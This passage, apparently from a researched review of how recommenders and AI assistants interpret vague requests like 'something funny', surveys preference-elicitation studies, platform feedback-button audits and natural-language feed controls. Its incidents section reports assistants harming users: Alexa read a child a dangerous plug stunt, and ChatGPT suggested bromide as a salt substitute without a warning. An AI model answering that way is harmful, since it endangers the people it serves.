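Biyik and colleagues found that a γ of 0.5 worked well. Their system looks only one question ahead, so it can miss pairs of questions that are useful only together.

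One study compared three types of question. In the first, the viewer picks the best of five films. In the second, she says whether she wants more or less of an attribute, such as humor, than the five films have. In the third, she picks a film and then says whether she wants something funnier or less funny than that one.

The question that combined picking a film with asking about an attribute worked best. With simulated viewers based on MovieLens ratings, it improved the ranking of recommended films by 10 to 20% over picking a film alone. Asking only about an attribute did worst, probably because viewers' tastes also depend on qualities that no tag describes. Questions chosen at random did fairly well, perhaps because a random set of films is varied.

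The system also did better when it allowed for uncertainty about what "funny" means. If few people have used a tag, or they have used it inconsistently, the system can average over several possible directions for it, and so draw weaker conclusions from "funnier". On the MovieLens data, this improved the ranking by up to 10 to 20% compared with treating one direction as certain.

All of these results come from simulations. The MovieLens test used 16 simulated viewers, who answered according to the same formula the system used to interpret their answers. Biyik and colleagues did not model subjectivity, so every viewer meant the same thing by "funny". They say that tests with real users are still needed.

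A request for something "funnier" could mislead a recommender, because people mean different things by the word. For example, a viewer might use "funny" for satire when the system has learned a direction for it that points towards slapstick. If she picks a satire and asks for something funnier, she wants sharper satire, but the system moves her towards slapstick. Her choice of film is safer evidence, because learning from it doesn't depend on what she means by "funny". That is a second reason to have her pick a film first, though nobody has tested it.

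### The burden on users

Several trials with people measured both what questions achieve and how much they burden the user. Li, Tamkin and colleagues (2023), in *Eliciting Human Preferences with Language Models*, compared ways for GPT-4 to learn a person's preferences in five minutes. *CollabLLM* (2025) reports on an assistant trained to collaborate over a whole conversation. Zheng, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Is That Clear?*, studied how questions affect what people do with the answer.

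| Study | People | Comparison | Result | Effort |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Li and colleagues | 388 | GPT-4's questions or examples, against writing a paragraph or labelling existing items | Yes-or-no questions gave better predictions than a paragraph in all three subject areas, though not always significantly | No more mentally demanding than writing a paragraph, and often less |
| *CollabLLM* | 201 | Trained assistant, against the untrained model with and without a prompt to be proactive | 63.8% found the trained assistant highly engaging, against 42.6% for the untrained model | 10.4% less time than the untrained model, 15.6% less than the prompted one |
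| Zheng and colleagues | 180 | Two questions before a recommendation, against none | Satisfaction of 5.3 out of 7, against 4.9 | Answering rated 2.8 out of 7 for extra effort |

Li and colleagues ran experiments on online articles, the ethics of stealing bread and rules for valid email addresses. GPT-4 predicted people's choices of articles significantly better when it had asked them open questions than when they had spent the time labelling existing articles. People found it easier to answer yes-or-no questions or judge examples than to write a paragraph.

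Their paragraphs weren't always reliable either. One person wrote that email addresses should end in .com or .co.uk, then accepted one ending in .edu. Similarly, someone who writes that they only like clever humour could still laugh at slapstick.

Li and colleagues also checked whether talking to GPT-4 had changed people's preferences, as Slovic's work suggests it might. People who had talked to it judged the test items much like people who had only written a paragraph. That is mildly reassuring, but the comparison was between groups, so it would not detect changes in opposite directions that cancelled out.

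Judging by the times in *CollabLLM*, people spent about 6% longer with the model when it was only prompted to be proactive than when it had no such prompt. In Kim and colleagues' trial, the prompted assistant also got the fewest high ratings, and some of its users felt that it wasted time before starting. Telling a model to ask more questions doesn't reliably produce good ones.

People may find comparisons no easier than other kinds of feedback. In *Asking Smarter Questions* (2026), 12 people answered questions about which of several options they preferred, and 12 others gave physical demonstrations. The two groups' workload ratings did not differ detectably, although groups this small could hide a real difference.

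Zheng and colleagues found a drawback of clarifying questions that effort ratings don't measure. In their experiment, an assistant recommended products such as earbuds and smart locks, as well as flats. Half the participants first answered two questions about their preferences, and their recommendations followed those answers. Two of every three recommendations broke one of the requirements in the participant's instructions. For example, someone who needed a lock within a week and preferred to install it themselves might get a self-install lock that took two weeks to arrive.

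People who had answered questions felt better understood than those who had not, and they asked for changes to suit their tastes less often (in 11% of cases, against 19%). But they also spent less time reading each recommendation (55 seconds, against 81) and accepted more of the faulty ones unchanged (52%, against 39%). They missed faults most often in the parts of the decision that the assistant had asked about, accepting 60% of recommendations with a fault there and 43% of those with a fault elsewhere.

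The questions don't seem to have made people worse at telling good recommendations from bad. People who answered questions accepted correct recommendations 24 percentage points more often than faulty ones, compared with 22 points for the others. They were more willing to accept both kinds, which helps when the recommendation is right. Zheng and colleagues can't say how much of this willingness came from being asked questions and how much from getting a recommendation that suited the person's tastes.

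They suggest that assistants check their own answers most carefully on the topics they have asked about. If an assistant asks a viewer whether she prefers satire or slapstick and then finds her a satire, she may be less likely to check whether it suits her six-year-old.

None of these trials measured the penalty for asking a question, which the value-of-information formula includes. A rating of 2.8 out of 7 suggests that two multiple-choice questions bother people very little, but it doesn't show how much better the recommended film would have to be to justify a third question.

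### Which question suits which kind of subjectivity

Radlinski and colleagues' three forms of subjectivity call for different questions, but no trial has grouped people by how they differ in their use of a word and then compared types of question. The conclusions below are therefore inferences, some better supported than others.

For degree subjectivity, a recommender can naturally ask whether the viewer wants something funnier or less funny than the films on the screen. Balog and colleagues' raters largely agreed on such comparisons. Biyik and colleagues' simulations support this use best, because the simulated viewers wanted different amounts of humour but meant the same thing by it.

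The sweater study gives some support to Radlinski and colleagues' advice to handle sense subjectivity by asking about particular items, since people could often state a preference once they had seen examples. A system could have a viewer choose among films that are funny in different ways before asking whether she wants something funnier. An open question about her sense of humour might work if she has thought about it, but the image trial can't show that, because its participants were describing a photograph.

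For compositional subjectivity, asking directly about the simpler properties works only if the person knows what they are. If someone who wants a "safe" car doesn't know what traction control does, the assistant should explain it before asking. The sweater study supports explaining first, but it showed only that people could state a preference after the explanation.

If a viewer asks for "something funny", an assistant could therefore ask who is watching, then show a satire, a slapstick film and a gentle comedy that would all suit everyone watching. She could pick one or ask for something funnier. She would have to answer one easy question and make one choice she might have had to make anyway.

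## Deployed services: audits, field experiments, incidents and surveys

Video services usually show viewers a feed instead of asking them questions. A viewer who dislikes a video can click a button such as "Not interested", but the click is a vague request. Someone who rejects a clip of a man falling off a ladder may be tired of that clip, that channel or slapstick in general, and the service has to work out which. Outsiders can't see how it does this, but they can check what it recommends next.

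### YouTube's feedback buttons

Mozilla, the organisation behind the Firefox browser, audited these buttons with 22,722 volunteers between December 2021 and June 2022. The volunteers installed a browser extension that, as Mozilla's *Quantitative study* explains, randomly assigned each of them to one of six groups. For five groups, the extension added a "Stop Recommending" button to YouTube. In four of these, the button sent YouTube one of the service's own feedback signals, and in the fifth, the control group, it sent nothing. The sixth group never saw the button.

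About 6,100 volunteers rejected at least one video, for a total of 30,314 rejections. Mozilla paired each rejected video with every video that YouTube later recommended to the same person, and counted the later video as a bad recommendation if the two were too similar. Research assistants judged the similarity of 44,434 pairs, and a program trained on their judgments estimated it for the rest of the 163 million pairs.

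In the table, each group's rates come from Tubefilter (2022), and the share of bad recommendations that each signal prevented comes from Mozilla's *Does this button work?*.

| Signal sent to YouTube | Bad recommendations among hand-rated pairs | Bad recommendations prevented |
|---|---|---|
| None (control group) | 39% | |
| "Not interested" | 35% | 11% |
| "Dislike" | 35% | 12% |
| "Remove from watch history" | 28% | 29% |
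| "Don't recommend channel" | 22% | 43% |

The rates in the middle column are shares of video pairs, although Tubefilter described the 39% as a share of participants. Mozilla had deliberately given its assistants many pairs that were likely to be similar. Mozilla's *Meager and inadequate* puts the control group's rate across all pairs at about 2.3%. If the best button reduced that rate by the same proportion, the rate would fall to about 1.3%.

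The 2.3% figure also understates what a viewer would notice. Volunteers who rejected any videos rejected about five on average, and each new recommendation was paired with each of those five. Up to about 11% of such a person's recommendations could therefore resemble a video she had rejected.

Mozilla concluded that the buttons were inadequate because even the best one prevented less than half of bad recommendations. YouTube objected that its controls "do not filter out entire topics or viewpoints", because doing so could create echo chambers, according to the Washington Examiner's *YouTube ‘dislike’ button rarely shifts recommendations, study finds*. Mozilla accepts that one click perhaps shouldn't suppress a whole topic.

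The disagreement is partly about what the click means. In one of Mozilla's examples, a volunteer rejected a video about the scariest twist endings in horror films, and YouTube later recommended one about the scariest opening scenes. Mozilla counted this as a bad recommendation, but a horror fan who hates spoilers could reject the first video and enjoy the second. Thoughtworks, a consultancy that worked with Mozilla to measure similarity, noted that whether two videos seem alike depends on the viewer's interests.

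"Don't recommend channel" is a fairer test because its meaning is much clearer. With the button, about 0.1% of later recommendations came from the same channel as the rejected video, compared with about 0.4% in the control group. Some volunteers may have gone back to the channel on their own, though Mozilla doubted that this explained every case. Mozilla also noted that the two most effective buttons can be read as specific instructions, while the other two express a taste. YouTube may have trouble interpreting the vaguer signals, but it could equally have chosen to give them less weight.

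### Why later audits found stronger effects

Liu, Wu and Resnick (2023), in *How to Train Your YouTube Recommender to Avoid Unwanted Videos*, found almost the opposite. Clicking "Not interested" removed an average of 88% of recommendations on an unwanted topic from YouTube's homepage. The study used sock puppets, accounts that a program operates as if it were a person. Each account watched 40 videos on one topic, such as atheists' criticism of religion, then repeated a single strategy for removing that topic. "Not interested" worked best of the six strategies tested.

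The two audits measured different things. The sock puppets repeatedly rejected videos on the topic and never watched it again, while Mozilla's volunteers rejected whatever annoyed them and could watch something similar the same evening. The 88% figure also applies only to the homepage. No strategy significantly reduced the topic among the videos that YouTube suggests beside one that is playing. Mozilla's overall figures combine both places, and Mozilla also found the buttons slightly less effective beside a playing video.

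These differences don't fully explain why "Don't recommend channel" was the most effective button in Mozilla's audit but did worse than "Not interested" in Liu and colleagues' study. Each topic in that study covered many channels, and blocking them one by one is a slow way to clear a topic. But in Mozilla's audit, that button was also the best at preventing similar videos from other channels.

In *When 'For You' Isn't For You*, Kaplan, Patel and colleagues (2026) found a way to compare TikTok accounts with identical histories. They recorded the data one account sent to TikTok as it watched videos, then sent the same data from new accounts, so that TikTok treated those accounts as if they had watched the videos too. They could then have each copy behave differently.

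In the first test, the original account had watched cooking videos. Cooking videos made up 30.5% of the next 200 videos for copies of it that kept watching them, 16% for copies that skipped them, and 4.75% for copies that marked them "Not Interested". The 4.75% share was statistically indistinguishable from the share for accounts with no history. The copies that used the "Not Interested" button had first watched each cooking video, so TikTok gave the button more weight than the viewing.

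Kaplan and colleagues then ran 15 longer experiments on cooking, fitness and sports betting. In ten experiments, the button reduced videos on the topic significantly more than skipping did, and the other five showed no significant difference. After 200 videos, some accounts stopped rejecting the topic and started watching it again. In 11 experiments, accounts that had only skipped videos before this switch soon saw significantly more of the topic than accounts that kept skipping. The same happened in five experiments for accounts that had used the button.

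Kaplan and colleagues call this a relapse, but it isn't always a mistake. A viewer who starts watching cooking videos again may have changed her mind, in which case TikTok is right to recommend them. But a viewer who used the button to keep herself from impulsively watching betting videos would want TikTok to give it more weight than a few lapses. The behaviour looks the same in both cases, so TikTok could ask viewers what they want, or let them say how long a refusal should last.

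The sock puppets were also simpler than people. They had one interest, never liked a video or followed anyone, and didn't take up a new topic in place of the old one. Kaplan and colleagues say their results don't contradict users who found the button useless, because an effect can be statistically significant and still fall short of what people expect.

The two sock-puppet audits leave a bigger gap for requests like "something funny", because neither tested a soft attribute. Four raters agreed almost perfectly on whether a TikTok video was about cooking, but people would agree much less on whether two comedy clips are funny in the same way. The audits show that a service can learn that a viewer is tired of cooking videos, but not whether it can learn that she likes satire but not slapstick.

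### Finding the button and trusting it

Liu and colleagues surveyed 300 adult YouTube users in the United States, and 44% didn't know that the "Not interested" button existed. Of those who did, 83% had used it to remove unwanted recommendations, and they rated its effectiveness 3.42 out of 5. On TikTok, users have to open the "Share" menu or hold a finger on the video to find the button.

Mozilla's sixth group had only YouTube's own buttons, so comparing it with the others gives an idea of how much convenience affects feedback. Volunteers who saw the "Stop Recommending" button gave feedback about 80 times per 1,000 videos watched, compared with 37 times for those who didn't. Feedback varied so much between volunteers that this difference wasn't statistically significant. Among volunteers who had given feedback no more than 50 times in total, the rates were 50 and 23 per 1,000 videos, and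 the difference was significant. Excluding the people who gave the most feedback is a questionable way to test what increases it, but both comparisons suggest that one visible button roughly doubled feedback.

Mozilla also recommended that a button's label describe what the button does, as "Block future recommendations on this topic" does. Such a label would make the click less vague. Meta's *Instagram Explore AI system* says that "Not Interested" makes the system try to filter out "similar content", so users have to guess what counts as similar.

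Mozilla's *‘Nothing changed’* reports what 2,757 users of its extension said about YouTube's controls. Of those who had used the controls, 39% felt nothing had changed, 28% noticed a change, and 23% described mixed results. The respondents had chosen to install a tool for complaining about recommendations, so YouTube users in general may be more satisfied.

Their descriptions of what they did are more useful than the percentages. Some avoided videos they wanted to watch because they feared being recommended many similar ones. Others logged out before watching or used a private window. A recommender that learns from behaviour will misread all of this. For example, a viewer who understands how the service learns may skip a silly clip she would have enjoyed, which gives the service misleading evidence that she dislikes silly clips.

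The European Union's Digital Services Act requires independent audits of the largest platforms, including their recommender settings. According to *Beyond the Checkbox* (2026), YouTube's auditors reported comparing recommendations before and after changing the settings, while Meta's auditors reported only that Facebook's setting existed and was easy to reach. The paper criticises these audits for overlooking how users experience the controls.

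### Twitter's ranking against what users said they wanted

Buttons give a service a little explicit feedback. In *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media*, Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2023) looked at what might happen if a service ranked everything by explicit feedback. In February 2023, they recruited 806 Twitter users in the United States. For each person, they collected the first ten tweets from Twitter's engagement ranking and the ten newest tweets from accounts the person followed. Participants then rated the tweets in random order, without being told which list each came from.

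People rated how much they wanted to see tweets like each one they were shown. Overall, they rated tweets from the engagement ranking very slightly higher than the newest tweets, by 0.06 standard deviations, but they rated its political tweets lower, by 0.18. The engagement ranking also chose angrier tweets (by 0.47 standard deviations) and more tweets that were hostile to the reader's political opponents (by 0.24). Twitter's own experiments had shown that people spend more time on the service with the engagement ranking, even though in this study it chose political tweets that people wanted less than the newest ones.

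Milli and colleagues then built a third list for each person. They scored every tweet 1 if the person wanted more like it, 0 if they were indifferent and −1 if they did not want more, then kept the ten highest-scoring tweets, breaking ties at random. The tweets in this list expressed less anger and were less partisan than those in the engagement ranking, and they made people happier.

However, the list was less partisan almost entirely because it contained fewer tweets from the other political side. Hostility towards the reader's own side fell, while hostility towards the other side stayed about the same. If a service ranked comedy this way, a viewer might stop seeing jokes about her own party but still see jokes about the other. Her feed would be more one-sided, though that may be what she wants from "something funny".

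The drawback may be avoidable. When Milli and colleagues broke ties in favour of less hostile tweets, the list contained much less hostility towards the other side and no longer favoured the reader's own side. Ties are common because there are only three possible scores, so a service can pursue another goal without overriding people's stated preferences.

The study compared lists but never changed anyone's feed. The third list was bound to match people's stated preferences because it consisted of tweets they had already approved, and the study doesn't show whether they would have been more satisfied after a month of seeing such tweets. Each list also drew on only about 20 tweets, half of them chosen for engagement. Twitter could choose from far more, perhaps including civil tweets from the other side that the reader would welcome. A real service would also have to predict most of the ratings,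 since few people will rate everything they see.

### Requests in the user's own words

Since 2025, several large services have let people type what they want, as Netflix does in its search beta. Spotify began testing Prompted Playlist in New Zealand in December 2025 and has since launched it in the United States, Canada, Britain and several other countries. The user describes a mood or an occasion, and Spotify makes a playlist from the description, the user's listening history and current trends. Spotify's *Plot Twist* describes a later version for audiobooks.

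YouTube lets viewers describe what they want in two ways. According to YouTube, a viewer can ask for a set of recommendations by typing, for example, that she wants videos to help her relax at night. She can also describe a whole feed, a feature that YouTube calls experimental and offers only in English in the United States. heise online reports that YouTube began testing these custom feeds in November 2025 and that they work only for people with watch history switched on.

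Meta's services mainly let people state their preferences by topic. Instagram's *Introducing a new way to see and control your algorithm* (2025) announced a page that lists the topics Instagram has inferred a person likes and lets them ask for more or less of each. The page first covered short videos in the United States. By June 2026 it covered all of Instagram's recommendations worldwide, but only in English. On Threads, people can say what they want to see in a public post that begins "Dear Algo" (Meta, *Control Your Threads Feed With New Dear Algo Feature*, 2026).

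The designs differ in how long a request lasts and where it applies. Threads changes the feed for three days, which suits a football final or a series someone hasn't finished watching. YouTube and Spotify keep the request in a separate feed or playlist, so a user could have one for family evenings and another for herself. Instagram applies a change everywhere until the user revises it. That works for lasting tastes, but a parent who asks for children's comedy on Friday may have to remember to undo it on Saturday.

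Most of these services also use a person's past behaviour to interpret their requests. Spotify uses everything a listener has played since joining. This can help it work out what she means by "funny" or "relaxing", but it can also lead it to recommend old favourites. She can guard against that by asking for artists she hasn't heard. Threads lets people repost someone else's "Dear Algo" request to apply it to their own feed. This is safe for a request for "podcasts", but someone who copies a request for "funny posts" may not find the same things funny as the person who wrote it.

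None of these companies seems to have published a comparison of people with and without the new controls. Spotify reports only that more than half of the people who used Prompted Playlist for podcasts found a show that was new to them. Without a comparison group, nobody can tell how many would have found one anyway. They also may not have liked the new show, and it may not have fitted their request.

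Goyal, Choi and Chandrasekharan (2025), in *PILOT*, built a tool for controlling feeds on the social network Bluesky and had ten people try three versions, each with more controls than the last. More controls didn't necessarily feel like more work. People's experience depended more on whether they could check what a control had done and correct it. The study is small, but it suggests that a comparison of controls should look at whether users can do both. Spotify's one-line reason for each song and Instagram's labels, such as "From Running", may help users check. But a viewer can't tell from a topic label how the service interpreted "funny".

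### Three incidents

Incidents show that a failure can happen and sometimes why, but not how often. The press hears mostly about shocking failures, so a minor one, such as recommending a dull comedy, never counts as an incident.

In December 2021, a ten-year-old girl in the United States was doing physical exercises with her mother, following a teacher's videos. She wanted another exercise, so she asked Amazon's voice assistant, Alexa, for a challenge. The BBC reported in *Alexa tells 10-year-old girl to touch live plug with penny* (2021) that Alexa suggested a stunt that could have electrocuted her, but her mother was there and stopped it.

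Alexa lacked two facts about the request: a child was asking, and by "challenge" she meant exercise. It had also taken the stunt from a web page that described it as a danger, but read out the instructions without the warning. Alexa could have avoided this error without knowing more about the user, since nobody of any age should try the stunt. Amazon said it had fixed the error as soon as it found out, but didn't explain how.

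In December 2014, Facebook misread a user's history. Its Year in Review feature collected users' photos from the past year and advertised the result in their feeds. In *Inadvertent Algorithmic Cruelty* (2014), the web designer Eric Meyer described seeing the face of his daughter, who had died that year, surrounded by drawings of people dancing. Meyer had not requested the collection and had been avoiding the feature.

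Facebook had the photo but did not know what it meant to Meyer. Friends often respond to a bereavement with many likes and comments, so a program that treats these as signs of a happy memory will choose painful photos too. Meyer suggested that Facebook ask people whether they wanted a preview before showing them any photos. The product manager responsible apologised. In 2015, Facebook let users exclude particular people and dates from a similar feature, On This Day. That helps, but a grieving parent has to find the setting first, whereas under Meyer's proposal Facebook would have asked.

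In *A Case of Bromism Influenced by Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2025), the doctors Eichenberger, Thielke and Van Buskirk described a 60-year-old man who wanted to cut chloride from his diet. After consulting ChatGPT, he replaced table salt with sodium bromide for three months and was hospitalized with paranoia and hallucinations. The doctors never saw his conversation. When they asked an older version of ChatGPT what could replace chloride, the answer included bromide and a note that context mattered, but no specific health warning and no question about why they wanted to know.

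Bromide is a reasonable answer for some purposes, such as cleaning, so the missing detail was what the man wanted it for. The value-of-information formula shows why a system should ask even if very few people plan to eat the substitute. If one person in a thousand plans to, a question that would prevent the harm is worth asking when poisoning one person is more than a thousand times as bad as making one person answer a question.

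### Surveys of shoppers

Two reports from autumn 2026 suggest that many people are unhappy with AI shopping advice. *Shoppers burned by bad AI recommendations* (Walk-Morris, 2026) covered a survey by the consumer-review site SmartCustomer in which some shoppers regretted following an AI's advice. Most respondents also thought AI companies bore at least some responsibility for the integrity of the sources behind their recommendations. *AI is changing how consumers shop, but bad recommendations could cost brands* (Broderick, 2026) reported research in which consumers rejected about six in ten products that AI shopping assistants suggested.

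Neither result measures how often assistants misread requests. Suppose a shopper asks for "a good gift" and an assistant suggests five things her friend would love. If she buys one, she has rejected 80% of the suggestions, even though the assistant understood her. A rejection rate of 60% could mean that she seriously considered two of the five, which would be a good result for a vague request. She may also reject a suitable gift because it costs too much or won't arrive in time. Suggesting a gift over her budget is the assistant's error if she had mentioned the budget, and if she hadn't, the assistant could have asked.

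Regret has other causes too. A shopper can regret buying a kettle that breaks after a week, even if it was exactly the kind she wanted. The assistant may also have understood the request but relied on misleading reviews, a possibility raised by the SmartCustomer question about sources.

Acceptances can be just as misleading as rejections. In the experiment by Zheng and colleagues, people often accepted recommendations that violated one of their own requirements. A survey that counted only rejections would have missed those errors. To measure how often assistants misread people, a survey would have to ask respondents what they wanted, what they typed, and why they rejected each product.
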